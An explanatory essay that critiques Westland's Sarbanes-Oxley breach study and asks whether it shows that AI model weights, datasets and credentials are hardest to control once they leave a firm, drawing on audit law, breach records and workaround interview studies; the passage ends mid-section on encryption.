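# Portable devices and AI security: does the Sarbanes-Oxley breach study show that model weights and data are hardest to control once they leave the firm?

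## Audited controls, breach records and what an AI developer has to protect

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), a 2002 US law passed after the accounting failures at Enron and WorldCom, requires public companies to report on their controls over financial reporting. The filings give researchers a standard yearly record, across thousands of firms, of whether managers and auditors think a company's controls work. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, compared these records with public records of data breaches and concluded that employees get around strict controls with portable devices (laptops, phones, drives, discs and tapes).

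Some of the most valuable things an AI developer owns are files. These include model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run the model. The first defense is the developer boundary, the line around the buildings, machines, networks and accounts that the developer manages. If strict controls at such a boundary mainly shift leaks to portable devices, they provide less security than they appear to. The SOX breach study is also useful because companies have filed tens of thousands of SOX reports and breach notices, while no comparable public record exists of losses at AI developers.

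The Sarbanes-Oxley breach study applies to AI developers only if the audits measured the kind of control that keeps files inside a firm and the breach records included the leaks that matter, and both conditions are doubtful.

### What the two SOX reports cover

An internal control is a procedure a company uses to prevent mistakes and misconduct or catch them early. A firm might require, for instance, that different employees approve and send each payment. SOX concerns a narrower category, internal control over financial reporting. eCFR's *§ 240.13a-15 Controls and procedures*, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, defines this as a process that gives "reasonable assurance" that a company's financial statements are reliable. The process includes keeping accurate records of transactions and assets, making sure that money moves only with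 management's authorization, and preventing or promptly detecting any unauthorized taking or use of the company's assets that could materially affect the financial statements.

Section 302 of the Act, in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, requires the principal executive officer and the principal financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and they accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, which they must have evaluated within the 90 days before the report. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any material weakness (a flaw serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts) and about any fraud, large or small, by people with a significant role in the controls. The Section 302 report is management's own statement on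 whether the controls are effective.

Section 404 requires management to report each year on the company's controls over financial reporting, assessing them as of the end of the fiscal year. At larger companies, the outside accounting firm that audits the accounts must also attest to that assessment. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists three groups of companies exempt from the auditor's attestation: those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, those with less than $700 million of such shares and annual revenue below $100 million, and, for up to five years, "emerging growth companies" with revenue below $1.235 billion.

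An effective opinion is a Section 404 conclusion that a company's controls work. According to GAO, management cannot call the controls effective if one or more material weaknesses exist, so an effective opinion means that nobody reported such a weakness. Westland treats the opinion as a sign of strict controls, but a company can have one without strict controls.

The outside check may soon cover far fewer companies. In May 2026, the SEC proposed requiring an auditor's attestation only for the largest class of filers and raising the threshold for that class from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares (Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, told the SEC that about 81% of the domestic companies in the agency's own analysis would by default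 have no attestation. The SEC had not approved the plan as of late September (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*).

The definition covers theft only where it could materially affect the financial statements, and a stolen laptop full of customer records may never do that, so neither report assesses security in general. In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of an SEC case against the software company SolarWinds, including the argument that weak cybersecurity had violated a separate but similarly worded legal duty to maintain "internal accounting controls". The judge wrote that this term "cannot reasonably be interpreted to cover a company's cybersecurity controls", as quoted in Radical Compliance's *SEC Lawsuit Against SolarWinds Gutted*. The SEC later dropped the rest of the case, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's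 *SEC Dismisses SolarWinds Lawsuit*.

### How breaches enter the public record

Most of the public record of US data breaches exists because state laws require companies that expose people's personal information to notify those people and, in many states, an agency such as the attorney general. Some of these agencies publish the notices they receive. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, has gathered breach reports into a database since 2005. Its *Data Breach Chronology FAQ* explains that the database is not complete and that staff curated it by hand until 2019. Westland's breach records come from those hand-curated years.

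According to *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017), a breach becomes visible only if the company detects it, the company notifies someone and someone publishes the notice, and some breaches are lost at each step. Retailers and other general businesses had the lowest breach rate of any sector in the data but the highest share of breaches caused by hacking, which the paper interprets as a sign that these companies fail to detect many of their breaches. Even when companies detected a breach, 39 states excused them from giving notice if they judged harm to customers unlikely, and 30 had an exemption for encrypted data. Twenty-two states required notice to the attorney general, and only seven published the details. Publication has improved since. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), 36 states now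 require a report to the attorney general or another agency, and 21 make the reports public.

Compilers of breach lists also miss breaches. For 2014, Bisogni and colleagues found 330 breaches in the Clearinghouse's list, which the SOX study used, and 783 in a similar list from the Identity Theft Resource Center. Westland cites an industry estimate that between 3% and 30% of breaches become public, a tenfold range that shows how uncertain the total is.

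A larger sample would not fix this, because the missing breaches are probably of different types from the recorded ones. An employee who loses a laptop usually notices soon, but a company may never learn that a file was copied, because the original stays in place. Encryption exemptions also keep some lost laptops out of the record. The mix of breach types in any database therefore depends on detection and law as well as on which breaches occurred. In the first half of 2026, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 1,969 breaches and attributed 58% to hacking, 1% to insiders (employees or contractors with legitimate access), and 2% to physical documents, portable devices and payment cards together. It could not determine the cause of 34%.

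Breach records can omit the theft of model weights because breach notification laws cover personal information, typically a name combined with a Social Security, driver's license or account number. If a thief took a complete set of weights but no personal data, those laws would not require the developer to notify anyone.

### Four things a thief might want

**Model weights** are stored in one or more files, whose total size is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the bytes each one occupies. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The machines that serve the model to customers need the weights constantly. Most employees do not, because they can send the model questions over an internal connection without touching the files. The exceptions are mainly researchers who retrain the model or study its internal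 workings. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organization RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes the thief's gain as "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run and adapt the model without paying for the research behind it, although a trillion-parameter model also needs a lot of specialized hardware.

**Datasets** vary far more in size. Ten trillion tokens of training text (tokens are the word fragments that language models process) take up roughly 40 terabytes at four bytes each. A collection of 100,000 worked examples for the later stages of training takes up only 200 megabytes at two kilobytes each, which is less than many phone videos, but may have taken experts months to produce. Data engineers and researchers handle this material daily, as do any outside contractors the developer hires to write or grade examples. A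 thief who takes a dataset saves the work of collecting and cleaning it but still has to train a model. If the dataset contains personal records, the theft also harms the people in them.

**Know-how** means the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They include techniques for cleaning data but not the raw data. Some insights fit into a few sentences, while a complete custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The same recipe often exists in code, in an internal document and in several people's memories, so a developer that locks down the code can still lose the recipe through the document or the people. A small research team can keep some methods to itself, but others have to be shared with engineers and technical support staff to be useful.

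Stolen know-how is less immediately useful to a thief than a working model, but its value can last longer. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a competitor's methods can replace a great deal of hardware. The RAND report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its behavior. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterward. A thief without the computing power, data and skilled engineers to train models could do little with stolen know-how except sell it.

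Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. For example, the core idea of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their assessment draws on the literature and on 20 experts whom RAND consulted in 2025, so it is good evidence of what practitioners fear but weaker evidence of how often such leaks occur.

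**API credentials** are secret strings, usually well under a kilobyte, that let software use a service such as a hosted model or a cloud account. Every program that calls the service needs one, so engineers, automated jobs and customers all hold them. Their value to a thief depends on what they unlock. A customer's key lets the thief use a model at the customer's expense and collect outputs to train another model. A key to the developer's cloud storage might give access to the datasets or the model weights.

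### Three tests of control

How hard it is to control model weights or data depends on whether the firm is trying to stop them from leaving, notice that they have left, or undo the loss.

Suppose that one engineer at a developer accidentally publishes an API credential in sample code, and another copies the weights of a two-terabyte model onto a drive. The credential is much harder to keep inside the firm, because a few dozen characters can slip into an email, a screenshot or a code file, whereas copying two terabytes takes storage space and time, which a control can limit. The credential's loss may be easier to notice, because a stranger who uses it leaves entries in the service's logs and charges on somebody's bill. The original weights remain on the developer's servers, so only a record of the copying, if the developer kept one, would reveal the theft. The developer can make the credential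 useless by revoking it within minutes, though this doesn't recover anything already downloaded with it. The developer can't revoke the stolen weights, which will run for as long as someone has the machines to run them, although they will become less worth having as better models appear.

So the credential does worst on the first test and best on the third. Even a sound finding that employees carry data out on portable devices would be relevant only to the first test. The other two determine whether weights and data are the hardest things to control once they have left the firm.

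## What the Sarbanes-Oxley study measured

The portable-device conclusion rests only on Westland's report that companies had effective opinions in 88% of portable-device breaches (cases of a lost, discarded or stolen device). No count of breaches in the 2018 preprint gives that figure. It does match a regression coefficient of 0.8772, but a regression coefficient is not a share of breaches, and this one is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

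Westland's main question was whether SOX reports, which critics had called costly and uninformative, contain any information about security breaches. The result about portable devices was secondary.

### Companies, breaches and years

Westland collected 170,647 company filings and kept the annual ones, which yielded 58,937 SOX reports from 3,398 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange or NASDAQ. The breach list held 388 major breaches from 2005 onward. Of these, 213 hit listed companies, affecting 184 companies, or about 5% of the 3,398.

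The list sorts the 388 breaches into eight types:

- hacking or malware (106)
- portable devices (103)
- unintended disclosure, such as an email to the wrong person (70)
- insiders (51)
- loss or theft of paper records (20)
- payment card fraud by means other than hacking (12)
- loss or theft of stationary computers (11)
- unknown causes (15)

These counts include breaches at unlisted companies, which the regressions exclude, and the preprint doesn't break down the 213 by type. If the mix was the same, listed companies had about 57 portable-device breaches, 28 insider breaches and 7 card frauds.

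Westland then paired each breach with the SOX report for the same company and year. The year is approximate because the breach list gives only the date each breach became public. Since a Section 404 report applies to the end of the fiscal year, the breach probably came before the opinion in many of the pairs. The test can therefore show whether certain opinions and certain breaches tend to fall in the same year, although Westland describes it as a test of whether SOX reports contain information about future breaches.

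### The regression, term by term

The main test covers only companies that had a breach. Its equation, with shorter symbols than Westland's, is:

breach = β₀ + β₁E₃₀₂ + β₂W₃₀₂ + β₃D₃₀₂ + β₄E₄₀₄ + β₅F₁ + β₆F₂ + β₇F₃ + β₈F₄ + β₉F₅

- The outcome, "breach", is 1 if the breach was of the type under study and 0 if it was not. Westland ran the regression separately for each of the eight types.
- E₃₀₂ is 1 if management called the controls effective in its Section 302 report.
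- W₃₀₂ is 1 if management reported a material weakness there, and D₃₀₂ is 1 if it reported a significant deficiency, which is a less serious flaw.
- E₄₀₄ is 1 if the company had an effective opinion under Section 404.
- F₁ to F₅ are fees, for the audit itself, non-audit work, tax work, audit-related work and anything else.
- β₀ is a baseline. Each of the other β's is a coefficient: the amount by which the predicted outcome changes when its term goes up by one and all the other terms stay the same.

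The portable-device claim depends on β₄. With a 0-or-1 outcome, a β₄ of 0.10 would mean that an effective opinion raises the predicted probability of that breach type by ten percentage points.

It is not clear whose opinion E₄₀₄ records. Westland defines the relevant item in the list of variables as management's assertion that controls are effective, but elsewhere treats it as the auditors' decision and faults them for "not catching these subversions". Westland also splits the Section 404 reports into 31,441 on "manual" systems and 27,496 on "automated" systems, and runs the regressions separately for each group. Section 404 does not require that split. The two counts would fit management's reports and the auditors' attestations fairly well, though the preprint does not describe them that way. Whatever the groups are, both sets of regressions use the same breaches and the same Section 302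 answers, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Westland calls this a fixed-effects regression, meaning one that gives each company its own baseline and uses only changes within a company over time. It suits cases where companies differ in lasting ways that the data don't capture. But Westland tested for such differences in portable-device breaches and found no sign of them (p = 0.62 and p = 0.50 in the two sets; a p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no real effect).

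In each set, the eight coefficients on the effective opinion, one for each type of breach, add up to zero within rounding. This happens when every observation is a breach of exactly one type, because anything that makes one type more likely must make the others less likely by the same total. The regression therefore seems to have excluded years without a breach. It can describe the mix of breaches but not their number, so even a solid positive β₄ for portable devices could be a composition effect (a larger share only because other leaks fell) rather than displacement (a real rise because another route closed).

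The coefficients on E₃₀₂ add up to 1 across the eight types, and so do those on W₃₀₂. Both sums should be zero if the regression has a separate baseline for each company, as the text describes. The tables may therefore come from a simpler regression without company baselines. If so, the fit statistics imply that it used only about 90 of the 213 breaches.

### Where the 88% seems to come from

Westland reports adverse opinions in 100% of card frauds and about 33% of insider breaches, and effective opinions in 88% of portable-device breaches. Calculating these percentages would require counting how many breaches of each type occurred at companies with each kind of opinion, but the preprint doesn't include that cross-tabulation. All three percentages do approximately match numbers in the column of coefficients on the effective opinion.

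| Breach type | Percentage in Westland's text | β₄, "manual" systems | β₄, "automated" systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card fraud | 100% adverse | −0.9953 (p = 0.006) | −0.9931 (p = 0.007) |
| Insider | about 33% adverse | −0.3209 (p = 0.67) | −0.3278 (p = 0.66) |
| Portable device | 88% effective | 0.8772 (p = 0.39) | 0.9591 (p = 0.35) |

The signs also fit, since negative coefficients became percentages of adverse opinions and the positive one became a percentage of effective opinions. This is an inference from the tables, because Westland does not explain how the percentages were calculated. But the preprint openly treats coefficients as rates elsewhere. In a regression of Section 404 opinions on Section 302 answers, the coefficients on E₃₀₂ are 0.155 and 0.175. Westland takes the reciprocal of each, gets about 6, and concludes that companies attest to effective controls "six times"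 as often under Section 302 as under Section 404. The Section 302 rate cannot be six times the Section 404 rate, because by the preprint's own figures roughly nine in ten or more of the auditors' opinions were favorable in every year from 2005.

An invented example shows why a coefficient is not a proportion. Suppose 98 of 100 breaches happened at companies with effective opinions and 2 at companies without, and half of each group involved a portable device. Then 49 of the 50 portable-device breaches, or 98%, happened at companies with effective opinions. The coefficient in a simple regression would be zero, because the probability of a portable device is 50% in both groups. The proportion is 98% only because nearly every company has an effective opinion.

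### How uncertain the coefficient is

The coefficient of 0.8772 means that an effective opinion is associated with an 88-percentage-point higher probability that a breach involved a portable device, if everything else in the equation stays the same. That would be an enormous effect, but the estimate has a standard error (its typical margin of error) of about 1.01. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a t-value of 0.87, and researchers usually look for about 2 before they treat an effect as distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to 2.9.

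A probability can only change by between −1 and 1, so this interval contains every possible value. The data are compatible with effective opinions making portable devices certain to be the cause of a breach, making no difference, or ruling portable devices out. In the second set of regressions, the interval for the 0.9591 estimate is about −1.1 to 3.0, which also contains every possible value.

An interval that wide suggests that the estimate depends on very few breaches. If the regression used about 90 breaches, and between 2% and 10% of companies had adverse opinions (roughly the range in Westland's account), only 2 to 9 of the breaches were at companies without an effective opinion. The effects of the Section 404 opinion and the Section 302 answers are also hard to separate, because the two usually agree. In the card fraud regression, the coefficients on the two "effective" terms are −0.9953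 and 0.9913, which cancel almost exactly. A single card fraud at a company whose two reports disagreed could produce both that pattern and the "100%", but the tables don't show whether it did.

Holding everything else the same is also a problem because a material weakness rules out an effective opinion, so changing E₄₀₄ and leaving W₃₀₂ alone describes a company that should hardly ever exist. It is more natural to compare a company whose reports are all clean with one that reports a material weakness and calls its controls ineffective in both reports. Adding up the relevant coefficients for portable devices (0.8772 − 0.6878 − 0.4239) gives −0.23, and the second set gives −0.19. On this comparison, the apparent effect changes sign, and a breach at the company with clean reports is less likely to have involved a portable device. None of the three coefficients differs reliably from zero, so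 this isn't evidence that good controls prevent lost laptops.

The preprint also does not correct for the number of effects it tests. Each set of regressions reports 48 coefficients, and three in each have p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would produce two or three. The three are the two card fraud coefficients and one on fees in the regression for lost paper records, so none concerns portable devices.

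Westland defends using a plain linear regression, rather than methods designed for 0-or-1 outcomes, partly on the ground that the data sets are "sufficiently large". A few pages later, Westland justifies adding further models with the opposite claim, that breach data are sparse.

### Lost laptops and dishonest employees

Even if the coefficient had been precise, it would describe the wrong behavior, because subverting a control is deliberate and the portable-device category covers devices that people lost, threw away or had stolen. A laptop stolen from a parked car counts as a portable-device breach, and so does a backup tape mislaid by a courier. Both can happen without any employee breaking a rule.

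The breach list has a separate category for insider breaches, which includes a case only if the insider "intentionally breaches information". An engineer who copied customer records onto a drive and sold them would belong there, even though the records left on a portable device. The insider category is therefore the place to look for subversion, and its coefficient on the effective opinion is negative. Taken at face value, this means strict controls go with a smaller share of deliberate insider breaches. With p-values around 0.66, that result is as uninformative as the portable-device one, but Westland drew a conclusion about behavior from the portable-device category, which doesn't record that behavior.

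A simpler explanation for portable-device breaches is that large companies own more laptops. Westland dismissed company size, writing that the only significant relationship was between employee numbers and insider breaches. But the accompanying table also shows significant relationships between portable-device breaches and both sales and number of employees (t-values of about 2.5). In the main regression for portable devices, the audit fee comes closest to significance (p = 0.09 and p = 0.10), and audit fees rise with company size.

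### What 88% would mean if it were a real count

Westland may have counted the cases and left out the table. If so, the 88% would need to be compared with the rate of favorable opinions for companies in general. In the preprint, that group's adverse opinions from auditors fell from 16.9% in 2004 to 10.3% in 2005 and around 2% by 2009, so about 90% of opinions were favorable in 2005 and about 98% from 2009 on.

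The 88% figure is slightly low compared with those rates. If listed companies had about 57 portable-device breaches, 88% would mean that about 7 were at companies with adverse opinions, while the general rates imply between 1 and 6. The gap is too small, and the numbers too rough, to show that weak controls are associated with lost devices. But the figures don't support the idea that portable-device breaches cluster at companies with unusually strict controls.

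Westland also compared listed companies that had a breach with those that had none. The share of effective opinions was practically the same in both groups (p = 0.76), with a 95% interval for the difference of −1.8 to 2.4 percentage points. This estimate is much more precise than any in the regressions, but it pools all types of breach, so it could hide an effect specific to portable devices.

### The other models

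Because breaches are rare and companies report few of them, Westland built two further models to extend the results. Neither helps the portable-device claim.

The first is a hazard model, which estimates how long a company goes before its next breach and whether that time varies with its SOX reports. The data for this were limited, since 213 breaches at 184 companies provide at most 29 intervals between successive breaches at the same company. For companies with no recorded breach, Westland assumed an average wait of 3,651 days, or ten years. There were too few cases to model each type of breach separately, so the results combine all types.

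The estimated wait until the next breach is 2,048 days for a company with zeros on all the SOX indicators. In the table of regression results, an effective opinion changes that wait by −175 days, so the next breach comes sooner. In the table of policy recommendations that follows, Westland gives the same number as +175 days and concludes that effective controls make breaches less frequent. All four SOX coefficients change sign between the two tables, and Westland doesn't explain why. The abstract's claim that a negative Section 404 report raises the frequency of breaches by about 8.5% depends on the reversed sign. The 175-day estimate was not statistically significant (t = −1.46).

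The model's R-squared, the share of variation in the outcome it explains, is 0.66%. Westland calls it "around 2/3" and says it "strongly supports" the model, apparently having misread 0.66% as 0.66. Westland also makes an error in illustrating the model's value. For a company that suffers a $100 million breach every 2,048 days, Westland puts the benefit of 175 extra days between breaches at $8.5 million a year. Spreading the cost over the longer interval saves about $1.4 million a year, less than the preprint's figure of roughly $2 million for the annual cost of a Section 404 audit.

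The second addition is an occupancy model, borrowed from physics, where such models describe how particles spread over energy states. It ranks companies by number of breaches and assumes that the number falls with rank r in proportion to r^−(1+α). It assigns companies with no recorded breach the same low background risk. It is the only model meant to describe all 3,398 companies, and Westland acknowledges that it failed to, with an R-squared of about 0.16%. For portable devices, its coefficient on the effective opinion is negative, the opposite sign to the 0.8772, and again not significant (p = 0.34 and p = 0.25).

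Westland also tested whether breaches influence the opinions by comparing companies' SOX results in the two years before a breach with those in the two years after. Only audit fees differed, which Westland attributes to general trends in fees over the period, and he calls the direction of causality "equivocal". The table for this comparison lists two p-values, 1.142 and 1.247, that must be errors because a p-value cannot exceed 1.

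### The later versions

An article with the preprint's title appeared in *Computers & Security* in 2019, and Westland returned to the subject at least twice. The first of these later papers, *Predicting credit card fraud with Sarbanes‐Oxley assessments and Fama‐French risk factors* (Westland, 2020), used machine learning to predict card fraud, the subject of the preprint's clearest result. The models separated companies with and without card fraud almost perfectly, but the SOX opinions had "little predictive influence". The best predictors were the identity of the company, audit fees and measures of how its shares behaved. If adverse opinions had really accompanied 100% of card frauds, when only a few percent of companies received them, they should have been among the most useful predictors.

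The abstract of the second paper, *Assessing Privacy and Security of Information Systems from Audit Data* (Westland, 2022), repeats the portable-device claim almost word for word but omits the 88% figure. It reports "high predictability" for portable-device, card and insider breaches. It also reports that audit scope and fees were significant predictors, while assessments of whether controls were effective were less significant.

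These two findings count against the claim about employees. That claim depends on the strictness of controls predicting portable-device breaches, and Westland uses the effective opinion to measure strictness. If fees and scope account for most of the predictive power, size is again the more likely explanation, because big, complicated companies pay more for their audits and have more devices to lose.

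### What Westland could reply

The preprint does not help answer whether strict controls drive employees to portable devices. Most breaches never become public, and a real relationship could easily fail to reach significance in 90 cases, so the lack of a significant result does not show that there is no effect.

Westland could also say that losing a device is often the last step in getting around a control. An employee who finds the company's secure system tiresome might copy files to a laptop that is then stolen on the way home, and the public record would show only the theft. This is the best argument for the claim, and such cases surely happen. Supporting it would require knowing how many of the 103 lost and stolen devices held files that their users were not supposed to have copied, which the category doesn't record. Many employees carried laptops full of company data because the company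 had issued them for that purpose.

Finally, Westland writes only that the 88% "suggests" that employees are subverting strict controls. The study does not support the stronger claim that portable devices are how people most often subvert them. Westland does not rank the ways around a control or estimate how often employees use any of them, and even in the raw list of breaches, portable devices come second to hacking.

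## Whether strict controls push leaks onto portable devices

When a company blocks one way of taking files out, more files may leave by another, an effect called displacement. For example, an employee who can no longer upload a large file to a personal account may copy it to a portable drive. Westland's claim that employees are "subverting" strict controls with portable devices implies displacement, and it could be true even though the SOX study does not show it.

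Devices could also look more important at strict companies for other reasons. Some well-meaning employees copy files to a laptop or drive because the approved method is slow or broken, and a few of them lose the device. Interviews with employees show that such workarounds are common. Devices may also account for a larger share of leaks only because leaks through other routes have fallen.

### Shares, rates and a worked example

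Suppose that 100 companies with weak controls have eight network breaches and two device breaches a year, and that strict controls then cut the network breaches to one without affecting the device breaches. The device share rises from 20% to 67%, even though nobody has changed their behavior and total breaches have fallen from ten to three a year. The table compares this composition effect with two degrees of displacement, also using invented numbers.

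| Per 100 companies a year | Network breaches | Device breaches | Total | Device share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Strict controls, composition effect only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Strict controls, partial displacement | 1 | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| Strict controls, full displacement | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

Devices cause most of the breaches in all three rows with strict controls, so a high share can't show which row describes the real world. The number of device breaches per company can, because it stays at two under a composition effect and rises under displacement. The SOX regressions appear to have compared breaches only with other breaches, which gives the share of breaches caused by devices but not the number per company.

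Displacement can also be partial. Suppose strict controls prevent seven network breaches but three more device breaches occur, offsetting about 43% of the benefit. The companies are still better off unless device breaches do much more damage than network breaches. If each did three times as much, the yearly total would rise from 14 units of damage under weak controls to 16 under strict ones.

Workarounds don't have their own row because they could produce any of these device numbers. If employees of the 100 companies carry sensitive files on 200 drives and lose 1% of the drives each year, there are two device breaches a year. If stricter network controls lead them to carry 500 drives, the same loss rate produces five breaches, which matches the partial displacement row even though no employee acted dishonestly.

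The breach counts would be the same, but the remedies differ. An honest employee will mostly stop using a personal drive once the approved method works well, and encrypting the drive makes its loss much less serious. Neither change would stop someone who wants to take the files. If workarounds are the main cause, copying to devices should be most common where the approved method is slowest and should fall when the company fixes that method.

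Even a rise in the recorded rate might reflect better detection rather than displacement. A company that tightens its controls may start keeping a proper list of its laptops and so notice the missing ones. Sokol and Wang, in *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security*, cite a study in which companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to have reported breaches. Those companies may have had more breaches, set up the committee because of earlier ones, or been better at detecting and disclosing them.

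A good test of displacement would track device breaches per employee before and after companies tightened their networks, and compare them with the rate at similar companies that changed nothing. It would also need to measure detection, for example by counting the missing devices each company found in a yearly inventory.

### What employees do when a control gets in the way

Security researcher Angela Sasse has worked with several groups of colleagues on why employees break security rules. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and concluded that employees weigh the benefits and drawbacks of following a rule, both for themselves and for the company. They argue that people comply only up to a certain point, so a company can draw on only a limited amount of cooperation.

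The idea partly supports Westland's reasoning, because each new control uses up more of employees' compliance budget. But it predicts rule-breaking wherever compliance takes the most effort, which may not involve portable devices. For example, an employee worn down by slow logins might share a password.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a larger interview study, found the same mixture. It analyzed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with employees of a multinational company. The paper uses "shadow security" to mean the homemade precautions of people who care about security but think they can't follow the official rules and still do their jobs. All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Still, 53 said that security mechanisms had blocked their work, and 43 had responded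 with practices the company didn't prescribe.

Thirty-eight employees had sometimes devised their own solutions because IT support was slow, and 13 described people using colleagues' accounts while they waited for access. Thirty-seven had written down passwords. Twelve kept copies of active files on their own machines because they had problems connecting remotely to the company's network, and one of them described moving large files to a laptop in the morning and back at the end of the day. Another employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them from it, which "isn't perfect" but was quicker than following the policy.

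The laptop copies show how Westland could be partly right, since a thief could take any of those laptops. But the employees made these copies because the network was slow. A company with bad connections would have the same problem even if its controls were lax, and a strict company might avoid it if its connections were fast.

Kirlappos (2016), in a doctoral thesis also called *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, looks more closely at USB drives in 30 interviews. These are probably some of the same 118, since the reasons for breaking rules in the thesis are much the same as those the paper attributes to an earlier analysis of its own interviews. The two works should therefore not count as independent evidence. The company had given encrypted drives to some employees and let others request one. Ten of the 30 used them, and 16 used unencrypted drives. Some found the encrypted drives too small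 or too much trouble for moving a single file. Others feared that the drive would fail just before a presentation.

Many employees broke a rule about drives because the approved drive was worse than their own. That isn't evidence that strict network controls pushed them toward portable devices.

In the thesis, some employees did switch channels after the company blocked one. Eight of the 30 employees said that the company's filter blocked websites they needed for work. Four of the eight downloaded the material at home and brought it in on a USB drive or emailed it to themselves. But these files were going into the company, so the danger was malicious software, not a leak.

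A strict rule about portable devices led three other employees to do the opposite of what Westland claims. They thought encrypted drives were too cumbersome and unencrypted ones too risky, so they stopped using drives and shared files in other ways, such as by emailing them to personal accounts.

More recently, *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) studied shadow IT (hardware, software or services that people use for work without the company's approval) at a large professional services firm in the Netherlands, surveying 450 employees and interviewing 32. More than 60% had installed unapproved applications for client projects, but 76% reported not using private devices or private email for work. Those who did use them mostly mentioned messages, calls and calendars rather than carrying files.

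One interviewee said that when the firm blocks a website somebody needs, "you grab your phone, where it is not blocked". Five of the 32 interviewees mentioned similar workarounds, while ten gave the reason that the approved tools lacked a function they needed. The firm managed its employees' laptops and phones and denied access to phones that lacked its management software, which may help explain why private devices were less common than unapproved applications.

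Together these studies make workarounds very believable but give little evidence of how often those workarounds cause leaks. The participants were volunteers describing their own conduct, and someone stealing files would be unlikely to volunteer. The workaround counts are therefore most likely too low, and deliberate theft is missing altogether. None of the studies compares employees under strict controls with similar employees under lax ones, so they can't show whether strictness raises the number of device leaks.

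Kirlappos and colleagues also concede that technical controls the company refuses to change may prevent workarounds from developing, although they will annoy and alienate staff. This weakens the case for displacement, because a control can move people to another channel only if that channel is open.

### Device losses in the breach record

The theft or loss of employee laptops caused a majority of breaches from 2005 to 2009, according to an analysis cited in *Do Organizations Learn from a Data Breach?* (Buckman, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2018). The paper's own sample covers 2,488 breaches from 2010 to 2016 and comes from the same Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database that Westland used. In that sample, hacking had become a leading cause, at 37%.

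This shift matters because Westland's study pools the years and its equation has no term for the year. Adverse audit opinions were also more common at the start of the period, so they peaked together with laptop losses. That alone would make weak controls look like a cause of lost laptops. This bias works against the claim that strict controls push leaks onto portable devices, so it can't explain the positive coefficient.

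US health records are the best place to follow the trend, because federal law requires health care organizations to report breaches of unsecured patient data, and the government publishes counts by cause and location. In a *JAMA Network Open* study of breaches affecting at least 500 people, hacking and other IT incidents rose from 4% of breaches in 2010, when theft was the leading cause, to 81% in 2024, TechTarget reported. There were 216 breaches in 2010, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *88% of breached patient records since 2010 tied to hacking*, so about 207 did not involve hacking.

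For 2024, the full-year figures are in the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (HHS is the US Department of Health and Human Services). Health care organizations reported 663 large breaches:

- hacking or other IT incidents (534)
- unauthorized access or disclosure (108)
- theft (16)
- improper disposal (3)
- loss (2)

The 129 breaches that did not involve hacking were about 38% fewer than the 207 in 2010. Their share of all breaches fell much further, from 96% to 19%, mostly because hacking grew. If the number of other breaches had stayed at 207 while hacking breaches rose to 534, their share would still have fallen to 28%. This is the reverse of the worked example, because growth in network breaches made every other kind look rarer than it had become.

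Theft of equipment and paper also seems to have declined in absolute terms. It was the largest category in 2010, so it probably accounted for at least dozens of breaches that year, compared with 16 in 2024.

Portable devices also account for a small share of breaches when these are counted by location. In 2024, organizations named a network server as the main location of the data in 418 large breaches, email in 164, a laptop in nine and another portable device in seven. The 16 device breaches made up 2.4% of the total and affected about 105,000 of the 243 million people whose data was involved. One ransomware attack accounts for 192 million of those people, but even without it, device breaches would account for only 0.2% of the people affected. The largest breach reported as a loss involved a misplaced USB drive with data on 4,265 people.

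Organizations reported 74,299 breaches affecting fewer than 500 people each for 2024. Laptops and other portable devices account for 1,230 of these, or 1.7%, while paper accounts for 60%. The share for portable devices is low even though smaller breaches might be expected to include more lost phones and drives than larger ones.

The figures for 2025 don't indicate a return to breaches involving portable devices. Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* describes small decreases in both hacking and loss or theft, and a 17.4% increase in unauthorized access or disclosure. The trend is less clear outside health care. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) counted 4,080 breaches across all sectors, but more than half of the notifications came from state agencies that publish only summary data. Only 17% of the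 available letters to victims mentioned a specific method of attack.

### What encryption did to the record

Disk encryption makes the fall in device breaches hard to interpret. Someone who finds or steals an encrypted drive can't read it without the key. Under the federal rules, an organization that encrypts patient data to the government's standard doesn't have to report losing it, because the data no longer counts as "unsecured".

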